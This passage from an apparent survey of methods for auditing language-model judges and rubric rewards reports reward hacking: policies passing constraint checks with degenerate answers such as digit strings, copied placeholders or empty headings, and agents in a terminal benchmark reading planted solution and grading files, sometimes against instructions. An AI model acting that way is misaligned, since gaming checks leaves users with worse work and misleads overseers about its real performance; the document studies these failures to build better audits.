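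Checking the tagged items with code did not make them safe from manipulation. Responses designed to fool the system got undeserved credit on 21.4% of the tagged items, compared with 13.7% of the items that the judge decided. The code compares values exactly, but a language model still has to extract them from the responses, so people conducting an audit should check at least a sample of the extracted values against the responses.

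Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, keep the judge's opinion and the code-checked results apart until the last step. The judge compares two responses on each judged item, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average, $s$. Code then checks requirements such as length or format, and the reward for response $o$ is

$$R(o) = s + \gamma \sum_{c} \phi_c(o)$$

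where $\phi_c$ is +1 if the response passes check $c$ and −1 if it fails, and $\gamma$ sets how much the checks count. Because the formula adds the checks up without averaging them, six checks can move the reward six times as far as one.

The system writes new judged items for every pair of responses, based on how the two differ, so an auditor can't prepare correct verdicts in advance. The checks depend only on the prompt, which makes them much easier to use in an audit. Jia and colleagues tested several ways of writing and comparing the judged items, but they don't report results without the checks, so we can't tell how much the checks contribute.

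These three systems fix how each item will be checked before the judge sees a response. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces ReVeR, which leaves that choice to a small judge that can write and run Python programs. The judge is meant to run a program for anything computable from the text, such as a word count, and to decide the rest by reading. In the examples used to train it, the judge ran a program 58.9% of the time.

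One case shows why it helps to check objective rubric items with a program. A user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter "p" appears at least 15 times. One response has 16 and the other has 13. ReVeR counted the letters with a program and preferred the first response in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a judge without tools, had the same item in its rubric but preferred the second response every time. In one order of presentation, it marked only the second response as having enough, and in the other, it marked neither.

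ReVeR also beat other systems of similar size on tests of instruction following, but those systems differ from it in training and method as well as in tools. Liu and Wang don't report how ReVeR performs without Python, but they did give Python and the same procedure to the model that ReVeR was trained from. That model averaged 57.0% across their tests, compared with 68.1% for ReVeR, so having the tool is not enough to make a model a good judge.

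Letting the judge choose how to check an item is a drawback for an auditor. The judge may count the words in one response with a program and estimate them in the next, and the program may be wrong. In 17.2% of the training examples, a program crashed or timed out. The auditor therefore needs a separate checker for each computable item, even when the judge has tools.

### How accurate judges are on single items

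Yu and colleagues measured their scoring model on 3,148 items, about three per response. Before training, the model scored 71.7% of the items correctly and got every item right in 51.9% of responses. Training raised these figures to 95.0% and 87.3%. On the items that need judgment, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 93.1%. However, the correct verdicts came from the combined votes of several frontier models, so the last figure measures agreement with those models.

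If the untrained model's errors had been independent, it would have got every item right in only about 35% of responses. The actual share was much higher, so the errors must have clustered in some responses. This clustering affects how large an audit needs to be, because 300 items from 100 responses provide less information about a judge than 300 items from 300 responses.

The results from Liu and Wang suggest that judges are less reliable on matters of degree. ReVeR divides its items into hard rules, which a response meets or doesn't, and principles, which get a score from 0 to 100. On instruction-following prompts, ReVeR agreed with the experts' choice on 75.8% of the pairs that hard rules decided but only 43.4% of those that principles decided. These agreement rates reflect more than the judge's accuracy, since the principles may have been badly chosen and the pairs that hard rules leave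 tied are probably harder. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a judge with a low error rate on objective items will be as accurate on the rest of the rubric. These figures also come from fixed sets of responses, and a judge's errors on rubric items can grow once a policy trains against them.

### What a whole-response score hides

If $\hat{s}_k$ is the judge's verdict on item $k$ and $s_k$ is the correct one, the error in the response's score is

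$$\hat{S} - S = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k(\hat{s}_k - s_k)}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

False positives and false negatives can cancel in a total score, as they can in an overall pass rate. Suppose the judge of the paracetamol response overlooks the warning about other products and credits advice about overdoses that isn't there. Both items have a weight of 4, so the total doesn't change, and an auditor who compared only total scores wouldn't notice that the judge got two of the five checkable items wrong.

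The weights also determine how much each error changes the score. Wrongly crediting the word limit would add 0.05, and wrongly crediting the maximum dose would add 0.25. A judge that is right on 95% of items could still distort the reward badly if its errors fall on the items with the most weight, so an auditor should report errors in points as well as the share of wrong verdicts.

Breaking results down by type can also reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the average. Jia and colleagues ran their system with two judges, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3-235B. On RM-Bench, a general test of choosing the better response, the smaller judge scored 92.4% and the larger one 93.0%. On the constraint questions in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2, they scored 26.9% and 73.5%. A developer who saw only the RM-Bench scores might reasonably have chosen the smaller judge because it is cheaper.

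### Whether the list and its weights are right

An item-level audit can show that a judge applies each rubric item correctly, but not that the items are the right ones.

In another case from Liu and Wang, a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The expert rubric required the response to ask for the missing information. Rubric-ARM's generated rubric instead required it to multiply an annual amount by the number of years. One response asked for the interest rate. The other assumed 3% and gave a total of about $337,000, when the correct figure on that assumption is about $291,000. Rubric-ARM's judge correctly found that neither response had done the multiplication, so an audit of that item would have found no error. The judge then preferred the second response because it at least gave a number.

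The weights can be wrong in the same way. A second answer to the paracetamol question could give the maximum as twelve tablets a day, which is dangerous, but meet the other five items. Its weighted average would be 0.75, higher than that of the original response, which scores at most 0.65.

Yu and colleagues guard against this by marking some items as essential. A response gets no reward if it fails an essential item or gets only partial credit on two or more. If the maximum dose were marked as essential, the dangerous answer would score zero.

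ReVeR uses a different rule. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and its average score on the principles is $\bar{p}$, its total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second part is always less than 1, so polish can't make up for breaking one more hard rule. But every hard rule counts equally. If the first five paracetamol items were hard rules, the dangerous answer would meet four of them and the original only three, so the dangerous answer would win again. The item verdicts are the same under all three scoring rules, but only one ranks the responses sensibly, and choosing between them requires someone who knows the harm an overdose can cause.

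### Generating rubrics

Because experts can't write a rubric for every training prompt, developers generate most rubrics with language models. The main risks are leaving out something important and including the same requirement twice. A repeated requirement counts twice in the score and makes an audit look larger than it is, since a judge that misreads one version will probably misread the other.

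Peng and colleagues start from an existing response and have a model list constraints that the response already meets. At least one response should therefore satisfy every constraint, which avoids most impossible combinations. They set length limits with a script. Yu and colleagues have several models draft items independently, to reduce the chance that they all miss something, and merge the drafts into one list. Code can check about 61% of the resulting items.

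Liu and Wang instead give the generator five tests for each item. The item must follow from the instruction or the type of task, allow for different good responses, apply to unseen responses, capture a real success or failure, and not repeat another item. The generator sees only the instruction. They argue that a generator that works from sample responses may overlook a requirement that the samples all meet or all violate.

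Jia and colleagues found the opposite approach more accurate for choosing between responses. Their system scored 90.7% on RewardBench 2 when it wrote rubric items from the differences between responses and 86.2% when it wrote them from the prompt alone. The two findings are compatible, because a requirement that neither response meets doesn't help in choosing between them but still belongs on a list of what the task requires. An auditor needs items that stay the same from one response to the next, so writing them from the prompt suits audits better.

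Liu and Wang checked how complete generated rubrics are by comparing them with rubrics that experts had written from the instruction alone. Recall is the share of the experts' items that the generated rubric includes in some form. Precision is the share of generated items that match an expert's item.

| Rubric generator | Chat: recall | Chat: precision | Instruction following: recall | Instruction following: precision |
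|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 28.9% | 20.3% | 43.8% | 26.4% |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 25.3% | 24.2% | 41.0% | 31.9% |
| ReVeR | 31.1% | 37.5% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 29.3% | 39.2% | 39.0% |

Even the best generator missed more than two-thirds of the experts' items on chat prompts and more than half on instruction following. Some of the gap may come from strict matching, because a generated item counts only if it means the same as one of the experts' items. The experts' lists also have flaws. For the college question, the experts required a continuous paragraph without lists, although the user had not asked for that. For the savings question, they included no item to check the arithmetic, while ReVeR's rubric had one that caught the wrong total.

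The last row of the table shows a risk of reusing a training rubric in an audit. Liu and Wang trained the generator further, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to score the preferred response higher. A tie earned no reward, so the generator came to write more principles, which rarely produce ties. On instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%. Many of the experts' items that disappeared had a definite answer, such as whether the response is entirely in Spanish. Accuracy at picking the preferred response hardly changed, so a developer tracking only accuracy would not have noticed that the rubrics had become harder to audit.

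## Planting known answers and known errors in open-ended material

Word limits and objective rubric items miss much of what makes a report good, such as whether its parts agree and whether its evidence supports its conclusions. An auditor can test a judge on these qualities by planting an error in a sound report. If the auditor reverses one figure so that it contradicts the rest of the report, they know the report is inconsistent even though no single correct report exists.

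### Damaging a good answer

The simplest construction starts with a prompt and a good answer. The designer copies the answer, introduces one fault into the copy, and has the judge score both versions. The faulty copy should score lower, and the designer can check this without knowing what score either version deserves.

For *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo answer a varied set of prompts and then add 22 kinds of error to its own answers, including misspellings, events out of order, wrong names, ignored formatting instructions and wrong formulas. People read each damaged answer and kept it only if it deserved a lower score, which left 1,884. The researchers also collected 516 answers with harmless changes, such as paraphrases.

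The table shows how often a change made no difference to GPT-4-Turbo's score. The last column, where the judge was also given the original answer as a reference, shows how often the changed answer still got full marks. A perfect judge would have 0% in the first four rows and 100% in the last row.

| What the change affected | Answers | Score with explanation | Score with rubric | Score with reference |
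|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 528 | 57% | 85% | 26% |
| Facts | 483 | 54% | 73% | 11% |
| Following instructions | 379 | 57% | 80% | 49% |
| Reasoning | 494 | 25% | 33% | 4% |
| Nothing that matters | 516 | 71% | 96% | 63% |

Without a rubric, the judge changed its score for 43% of the long-form faults, but also for 29% of the harmless changes, so much of what looks like detection may be random variation. With a rubric, the figures were 15% and 4%. The rubric made the scores steadier, but an auditor who looked only at the damaged answers would mistake the drop from 43% to 15% for a large loss of accuracy.

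Llama-3-70B's results could mislead in the opposite direction. With a reference answer, it gave full marks to at most 5% of the damaged answers in any category, far fewer than GPT-4-Turbo. But it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless versions, so the low rate came mostly from strict grading overall.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) likewise pairs edits that should reverse the judge's verdict with changes to layout, wording or length that should not affect it.

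Code can also introduce the errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses five simple edits that work in many languages: cutting the final sentences, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names, and repeating sentences. Repetition makes an answer longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the repetitive version is rewarding length. These edits take little effort and are easy to reproduce, but some are crude. A text with its names deleted is obviously broken, and shuffling a list of unrelated tips may not make it worse.

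*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for judges and distinguishes three ways a planted test can fail. First, the planned change may not suit the criterion. Extra relevant detail, for example, should lower a score for concision but can raise one for coverage. Second, the edited text may not contain the planned change. Third, the text may contain the change without the expected effect, as with the shuffled tips. The system uses language models to check its tests, so an auditor who adopts it should have people check a sample of them.

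### Newer judges and longer reports

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer judges than those in the 2024 study, using the work of research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. A language model planted one fault in a report or in the record of the agent's steps and left the rest unchanged. Two annotators then confirmed that the edited version had the fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major problem.

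The benchmark has 472 pairs. A judge scores the two versions in each pair separately and succeeds if it gives the original a higher score. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest success rate on reasoning faults (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest on tool-use faults (54.5%) and report faults (47.5%). On report faults, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 35.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.5%.

A tie counts as a failure, so these judges aren't worse than a coin toss. A judge may detect a small fault but not deduct a whole point for it. Doddapaneni and colleagues found explanations that named the planted error even though the score hadn't changed, and widening the scale from three points to five helped slightly. The reason for a tie doesn't matter for training, since two responses with the same score get the same reward. But it matters to a developer trying to fix the judge, because a finer scale won't help if the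 judge never detected the fault.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected more of the faults in reports when they judged passages instead of whole reports. With a rubric, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. But judging whole reports worked better for some faults, such as drifting off topic, which a reader can't see from one passage. An audit that uses passages will therefore misstate the accuracy of a judge that scores whole reports in training.

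### A contradiction in a 2,000-word report

Suppose a policy has written a 2,000-word report on a six-month trial of a new bus route. An early paragraph gives the results:

> Average weekday ridership was 5,000 before the trial and 5,600 during it.

About 1,400 words later, the report concludes:

> Ridership grew by 12%, so the council should make the route permanent.

The designer swaps the two figures in the first passage, so that ridership falls from 5,600 to 5,000, and leaves the conclusion unchanged. The report now recommends the route because of ridership growth, although its own figures show a decline. A judge can find the contradiction by comparing two distant passages, without knowing anything about buses. The designer has to search the rest of the report for other mentions of ridership, because a table with the old figures would add a second contradiction and make the test easier.

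The designer also makes a control version that rewords the first passage without changing its meaning. The judge then scores all three versions several times, in separate conversations. The fault has registered if

$$\bar{S}_{\text{control}} - \bar{S}_{\text{damaged}} > \epsilon$$

where each $\bar{S}$ is an average score and $\epsilon$ allows for the judge's normal variation. Here are some possible results on a ten-point scale, with $\epsilon$ set at 0.5:

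| Original | Control | Damaged | Judge's explanation of the damaged version's score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.2 | Cites the falling ridership | The judge caught the contradiction |
| 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 | Asks for more detail on costs | The score fell, but perhaps for another reason |
| 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | Calls the writing slightly awkward | The judge reacted to the editing |
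| 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | Mentions the contradiction | The judge noticed it but took nothing off |
| 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | Praises the use of data | The judge missed it |

If the judge misses the contradiction, the auditor can ask it whether the ridership figures support the recommendation. If it answers correctly, it can find the contradiction when told where to look, and better scoring instructions may be enough. If it still fails, the auditor can show it only the two passages. If it then succeeds, that suggests the length of the report was the obstacle.

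A miss shows that the judge, as instructed, would give full credit to a policy whose report contained this contradiction. A catch is weaker evidence, because a judge that notices swapped figures may still miss a flaw that doesn't make two sentences in the report conflict. For example, the trial might have run only in summer, when more tourists take the bus, which would make the comparison with the previous months unfair.

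### Changing the sources

An edited report has a seam where the false passage meets text that someone wrote with the true one in mind. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, avoid the seam by planting the error before the answer exists. They start with questions from GaRAGe, a dataset that supplies source passages and an answer written by a person, and build each test as follows:

1. A language model picks one claim on which the answer depends, such as a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games.
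2. It chooses a plausible false replacement, here 35%, and rewrites every passage that states or implies the original claim.
3. Another model answers the question using only the altered passages.
4. The judge sees the question, the answer and the original passages, and decides whether the answer contains a factual error.

An answer that faithfully follows the altered passages is false according to the originals. The judge doesn't know that anyone changed the passages.

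A rewrite has to pass five checks, which a language model carries out with some help from code:

- The replacement is of the same type as the original and fits the grammar.
- A faithful answer to the question would change.
- Every rewritten passage supports the new claim, and none still supports the old one.
- The original value is gone, along with any details that would give it away.
- The original passages contradict the new claim.

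Of 300 rewrites, 275 passed. One that failed changed "two" to "seventeen" in a sentence about how many of Ethereum's 19 upgrades had moved its price. The question was about the benefits and risks of Ethereum for long-term investors, so a faithful answer might not have mentioned the number.

Three models produced 897 usable answers. Only 49% plainly repeated the false claim. Others refused, gave both versions of the claim, or answered without mentioning it. Altering the passages therefore doesn't guarantee that the false claim appears in the answer, so someone has to check. Selvam and Ghosh used GPT-5.4 for this check, which was also one of the three judges.

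Among the validated tests, the judges caught the error in 84.6% of their verdicts on answers that plainly repeated the false claim, but in only 66.7% on answers that gave both the true and the false version. On average, a judge was about as good at catching the false claim in its own answers as the other two judges were (a difference of 0.5 percentage points, well within the margin of error). But the models differed. Gemini caught the claim in its own answers 6.0 points more often than the other two judges did, while GPT and Grok caught it in theirs 3.8 and 3.7 points less often, although those two gaps could be chance. The result is only mildly reassuring for developers whose judge and policy come from the same model, and it comes from a task in which the judge can compare an answer with its sources.

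In 209 verdicts, the judges also flagged errors in answers that GPT-5.4 had labelled free of the false claim. A person reviewed 25 of these verdicts and found no clear false alarms. In 22 cases the answer had a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. One answer avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the commission with accounting rules that the sources attribute to another body.

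A response with a planted error is known to be flawed, but a response without one may still contain other errors. Planted errors are therefore much better for measuring false positives (flawed responses that the judge accepts) than false negatives (sound responses that it rejects). To measure false negatives, the auditor needs responses that people have checked for errors of every kind. Selvam and Ghosh use the two terms the other way round, because a "positive" in their study is a flagged error.

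The catch rate of 84.6% is far above the best overall results in *Time to REFLECT*, although both studies used recent models. The studies used different materials and gave their judges different tasks. Selvam and Ghosh's judges had the relevant sources and a single question to answer, while those in *Time to REFLECT* had to score a long piece of work and let one fault affect the score. As with constraints, the task closer to the judge's work in training is the better test, even though the results will probably look worse.

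### Planting insights for a summary to find

A designer can also plant content that a good response should include. For *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) generated collections of documents in which chosen insights appear in several places. A model then had to summarise the insights relevant to a question and cite the documents containing them. Because the researchers knew where each insight was, they could score the summary for coverage and correct citations. Without a search tool to narrow down the collection, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20%.

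That test measures the model writing the summary. To audit a judge, the designer can start with a summary that contains all the relevant insights and remove one. If the summary now has seven of eight insights, its coverage is 0.875, and a judge of completeness should score it below the full version. The designer can remove more insights to find out how large the gap must be before the judge lowers its score. Replacing a correct citation with a document that doesn't contain the insight tests whether the judge checks the sources or rewards any citation.

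Code can compare the cited documents with the designer's list, but it can't reliably recognise a reworded insight. If a policy wrote the summary, a person has to decide which insights it contains. The construction also leaves out the hardest part of summarising, deciding what matters, because the designer has already chosen the important points and repeated them across documents. In a real collection, the most important fact may appear only once, in a footnote.

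### Turning writing into multiple choice

Another approach leaves the material unchanged and turns the task into a multiple-choice question. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, take a prompt with two responses, one of which an existing dataset marks as better. They put the responses in random order and ask the policy to choose the better one. Code then checks whether the policy picked the letter of the response the dataset marks as better.

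They trained three models on about 20,000 of these questions and compared them with models trained on scores from a reward model, which is built to rate responses. The average gain across seven benchmarks was 3.29 points for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, 2.30 for a smaller reasoning model, and 0.50 for a model without built-in reasoning. Almost half of the largest gain came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4.

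Training on multiple choice alone made the responses very short, so the researchers added a small number of ordinary prompts scored by the reward model. The method therefore still relies on a scoring model that nobody has checked. Its gains also don't measure how accurately the trained models choose between responses.

An auditor can give the same questions to a judge, but the "known" answer is only an earlier preference. Somebody, or some model, once liked one response better. If a share $e$ of these labels is wrong and the judge truly picks the better response with probability $a$, then with independent errors it agrees with the labels at a rate of

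$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge agrees with them 90% of the time, and a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with them only 82% of the time. In half of the 18% of cases where the second judge disagrees with the label, the label is wrong. Reading the disagreements would correct much of the resulting underestimate of a judge's accuracy.

Reading the disagreements won't reveal errors that the judge shares with the labellers, such as a preference for longer responses. A reference panel likewise misses mistakes that its members share with the judge. Filtering questions by difficulty can also raise the share of bad labels. Zhang, Ding and colleagues dropped questions that the model answered correctly more than 85% of the time but kept those it always got wrong, which are probably mislabelled more often than the rest.

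### Hiding information from one writer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, get a known answer without preference labels. Their method, SpyRL, is based on a party game in which players try to identify a spy. In the summarising version, four players receive a full government report, and the spy receives a copy with 20% of the text masked. All five write summaries. Each player then votes for the summary that seems to come from the masked copy. The program assigned the spy, so it can check whether each vote is right.

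The players' reward for voting is 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one. Their reward for writing depends on the votes. If $m_u$ is the number of votes for the spy, $m_j$ the number for ordinary player $j$, and $\bar{m}$ the average for the four ordinary players, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta(m_u - \bar{m}), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_u - \bar{m}) - \lambda(m_j - \bar{m})$$

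where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the two parts. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, and one ordinary player gets the other two. The average for ordinary players is 0.5, so the spy's reward is −2.5. The wrongly suspected player gets −0.875, and the other three get 1.125 each. That player had the full report and may have written a perfectly good summary. Code can check the votes, but the reward for writing still depends on the opinions of language models.

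Over 100 games each of summarising and story writing, GPT-4o also tended to give lower quality rankings to texts by players who received more votes. This supports the method, although GPT-4o is itself a language-model judge. Ten doctoral students also ranked stories without knowing which model had written them. On one of two sets of prompts, they preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 80% of the time.

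In another experiment, the researchers kept the voters fixed while the writers trained. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark levelled off at about 72%, compared with 79.5% when both improved together. The researchers attribute the plateau to the fixed voters' failure to distinguish between increasingly sophisticated responses. This is another reason to repeat a judge audit during training.

To audit a judge with this game, the designer can give it the full report and five summaries and ask which writer had the incomplete copy. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. But the known answer is about what the writer saw, not how good the summary is. If the masked passage contained nothing worth including, the spy's summary could be the best of the five, and a judge that ranked the summaries correctly would fail the test. The designer can reduce this problem by masking a passage that people have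 agreed is essential.

### Leaving shortcuts for agents

For agents that work on a computer, a designer can plant an opportunity to cheat and record whether the agent takes it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder containing the solution and the grading tests to each of 89 programming tasks. Software watches the files and records any access. (The trap prompts that Guo and colleagues use with written constraints have a similar purpose.)

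With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed the files in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 15.9%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When told not to read the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but Gemini still read it in 16.3% of tasks.

Roth and colleagues studied the agents, not judges, but they released 2,225 records of the agents' work. An auditor could give a judge these records without the access log, ask whether the agent opened the forbidden files, and check the judge's answers against the log. The cases would vary in difficulty. Claude Opus 5 once told the user in its final report that it had read a file containing the reference solution, so a judge could catch that case from the report alone. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder, but it ran the files instead, reasoning that this might be allowed.

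The log shows only whether the agent accessed the planted files. An agent may open a file without using it, and cheating by other means doesn't appear in the log. If a judge reports cheating and the log is empty, someone has to read the record before counting the report as a mistake, as with the unexpected errors in Selvam and Ghosh's study.

### How realistic planted errors are

A judge's catch rate on planted errors is useful only if it is similar to the judge's catch rate on the policy's own errors. The rate on planted errors could plausibly be higher or lower.

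Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones because the rest of the text is sound. A model that misunderstands a subject tends to write a whole answer that fits the misunderstanding, so no passage looks out of place. Putting a false claim in the sources reproduces some of this consistency, because the answering model builds its answer around the claim. Editing an error into a finished answer usually doesn't, and the model that makes the edit may also leave traces of its own style, which could let a judge recognise the edited version without understanding the error.

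Planted errors may be harder to catch than natural ones, because there is usually only one and the designer has tried to make it subtle. A poor response often has several faults. A judge that misses each fault half the time, independently, will detect at least one of four about 94% of the time. Its miss rate on single planted errors would then greatly overstate how often it finds nothing wrong with such a response.

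Asking a model to write an entire bad response doesn't guarantee a correct label, because the response may not turn out bad. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the small model Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy a rubric and another to violate it, and another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged them. The judge credited the first and rejected the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and did the reverse in 17.8%. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, so most of these errors are probably the judge's, but a mislabelled pair would also produce a reversed result.

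*Time to REFLECT* compares its list of faults with failures in ordinary runs by research agents. The comparison helps show that the types of fault are realistic, but not that the planted examples are as frequent or as subtle as real ones. The paper presents its benchmark as a complement to human audits of naturally occurring errors.

Ludwick and Hsiao provide more direct evidence. They ranked 11 judge models by their results on planted tests of faithfulness to a source, then compared that ranking with one from FaithBench, in which people had labelled errors in summaries written by language models. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 means the same order. The tests from *Judge Reliability Harness*, which apply the same kinds of change whatever the judge is scoring, gave a correlation of only 0.10. With 11 models, both figures are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from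 about 0.5 to 0.96. Still, the results suggest that planted errors can identify the better judges if the designer fits the errors to the criterion being judged.

Planted errors can rank judges correctly and still misstate their error rates. If every judge caught 30 percentage points more of the planted errors than of the natural ones, the ranking would be right but every catch rate would be too high. To estimate this gap, an auditor can have experts look for errors in a sample of the policy's own responses, plant errors of the same types in other responses, and compare the judge's catch rates on the two sets. The experts will overlook some of the policy's errors, probably the subtlest, so the comparison may still overstate the judge's catch rate on natural errors.

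## What training does to constraint and checklist scores

The policy's errors also change during training, because each update favours whatever earned reward before. Keeping to a word limit or meeting a rubric item may be a fair sign of a good response early in training but a poor one once the policy has learned to pass the check without doing the task well. This form of reward hacking occurs even when code checks the responses without error.

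### Meeting the constraint without doing the task

Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on prompts with added constraints, using only code to decide the reward.

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Familiar constraints | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | Constraints not used in training | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | How often a judge prefers the response to another model's | 33.5 | 21.3 |
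| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The policy became much better at meeting constraints, including new ones, but lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score. AlpacaEval's prompts have no added constraints, so the loss came from changes in how the policy answered ordinary requests, not from having to satisfy a constraint. The mathematics and exam scores fell only slightly, which suggests that training changed how the policy answered but left most of its knowledge intact.

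Pyatkin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Many models write a usable recipe but break the rule. Models trained on constraints tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe, and they get full marks because the code checks only for repeated words.

Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the training constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues, and tracked the length of its responses to held-out prompts. The median fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and 18 by step 390. Short responses probably score well because they offer fewer chances to break a rule. At step 180 some responses contained little more than the required words, and by step 390 others consisted of empty headings or one phrase repeated many times. The reward had already reached its maximum of 1.0 at step 180, so it could not reflect the further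 decline in the responses.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained five model set-ups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and scored the same responses for both constraints and quality. Code checked IFBench's constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each response answered the request on a scale of 1 to 10. On average, the share of prompts with every constraint met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

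Quality fell by 2.05 points on the prompts where the policy went from failing the constraints to passing them. It also fell by 1.26 points on the prompts where the policy had passed the constraints all along, even though a worse answer could not have raised its constraint score there.

The problem also appears in widely used models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked a question with no constraint, it wrote an explanation that three judges rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed IFBench's check but was rated 2.00. Yoon and colleagues also compared three Olmo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning. All three met more constraints afterwards but gave worse answers, though other tasks in their training may have contributed.

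The quality ratings come from language models, which can be wrong, but a non-expert can see that a string of digits doesn't answer a question.

### Adding the task to the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues suggest combining the constraint reward with a score from a preference model, which predicts which response people would like better. Guo and colleagues object that this trades one ability against another. An experiment by Yoon and colleagues supports this objection. They gave Tülu 3 a small bonus if its response met at least one constraint and a stronger model rated its quality above a threshold. Quality reached 5.43, but the trained model met every constraint on only 26.9% of IFBench prompts. That is close to the 25.5% that Pyatkin and colleagues measured before training and far below the 44.6% they reached by training with the constraint reward alone, although differences between the two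 set-ups make this a rough comparison.

Guo and colleagues instead give no reward unless the response does the task. Their example is a request to write a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. Code that looks for the brackets will accept the placeholder `<<title>>` itself. To prevent this, they add IntentCheck, in which a language model works out what the user wanted and decides whether the response provides it. The reward is 1 only if the response passes IntentCheck and every other check.

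They measure the effect with trip wires, which are prompts that invite a shortcut. Code searches the responses for four kinds of trick: copied placeholders, lists with dummy entries, repeated characters or words, and section markers with no real section. If $T$ is the set of trip-wire prompts, the hack rate is

$$H = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{I \in T} h(I)$$

where $h(I)$ is 1 if the response to prompt $I$ contains a listed trick and 0 otherwise. IntentCheck reduced this rate from 14.53% to 7.60%.

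Guo and colleagues keep the trip wires out of the reward because a policy rewarded for avoiding the listed tricks could learn to avoid only those. The hack rate still misses any trick that isn't on the list. IntentCheck adds another judge to the reward, and the policy can learn to exploit that judge's errors too.

Trip-wire responses are useful in a judge audit. If the policy returns `<<title>>`, code can detect the brackets, and no reasonable person would call the response a title, so a judge that accepts it has produced a false positive.

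Goldstein and colleagues' section-by-section tasks include content requirements scored by a judge, so the reward also covers the task itself. Training on these tasks didn't shorten responses in the same way, and neither did training on a version with prompts closer in form to IFTrain's. This supports the view that the content requirements made the difference, although the topics still differed from IFTrain's.

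| Test | Change after training on IFTrain | Change after training with content requirements |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| Goldstein and colleagues' own benchmark | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

The 39.9-point gain is weak evidence of better writing because the benchmark uses the same scoring function and judge as the reward. The score would also rise if the policy learned to exploit the judge's errors. The two outside tests in the last rows are better evidence, but the changes there are small.

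### Keeping responses close to a normal answer

Yoon and colleagues designed a correction called CALIF that needs no extra judge. It uses a frozen copy of the policy from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to estimate how plausible a response would be if the user had made the request $x$ without constraints. For a response $y$ made up of $|y|$ tokens (words or parts of words), the measure is the average log-probability per token:

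$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A string of digits scores low here because the original policy would rarely answer an ordinary question that way.

Before training, the original policy answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The scores of these two answers, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, mark the ends of an acceptable range. If $v$ is the share of constraints that a new response meets, its reward is

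$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0 \\ v + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[v>0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell(y) > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments, and a stripped-down response can still earn 1.0 without it. But once every response in a group meets every constraint, even this small bonus alone determines what the policy learns. For example, if four of eight such responses also earn the bonus, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, so GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the other four −1.

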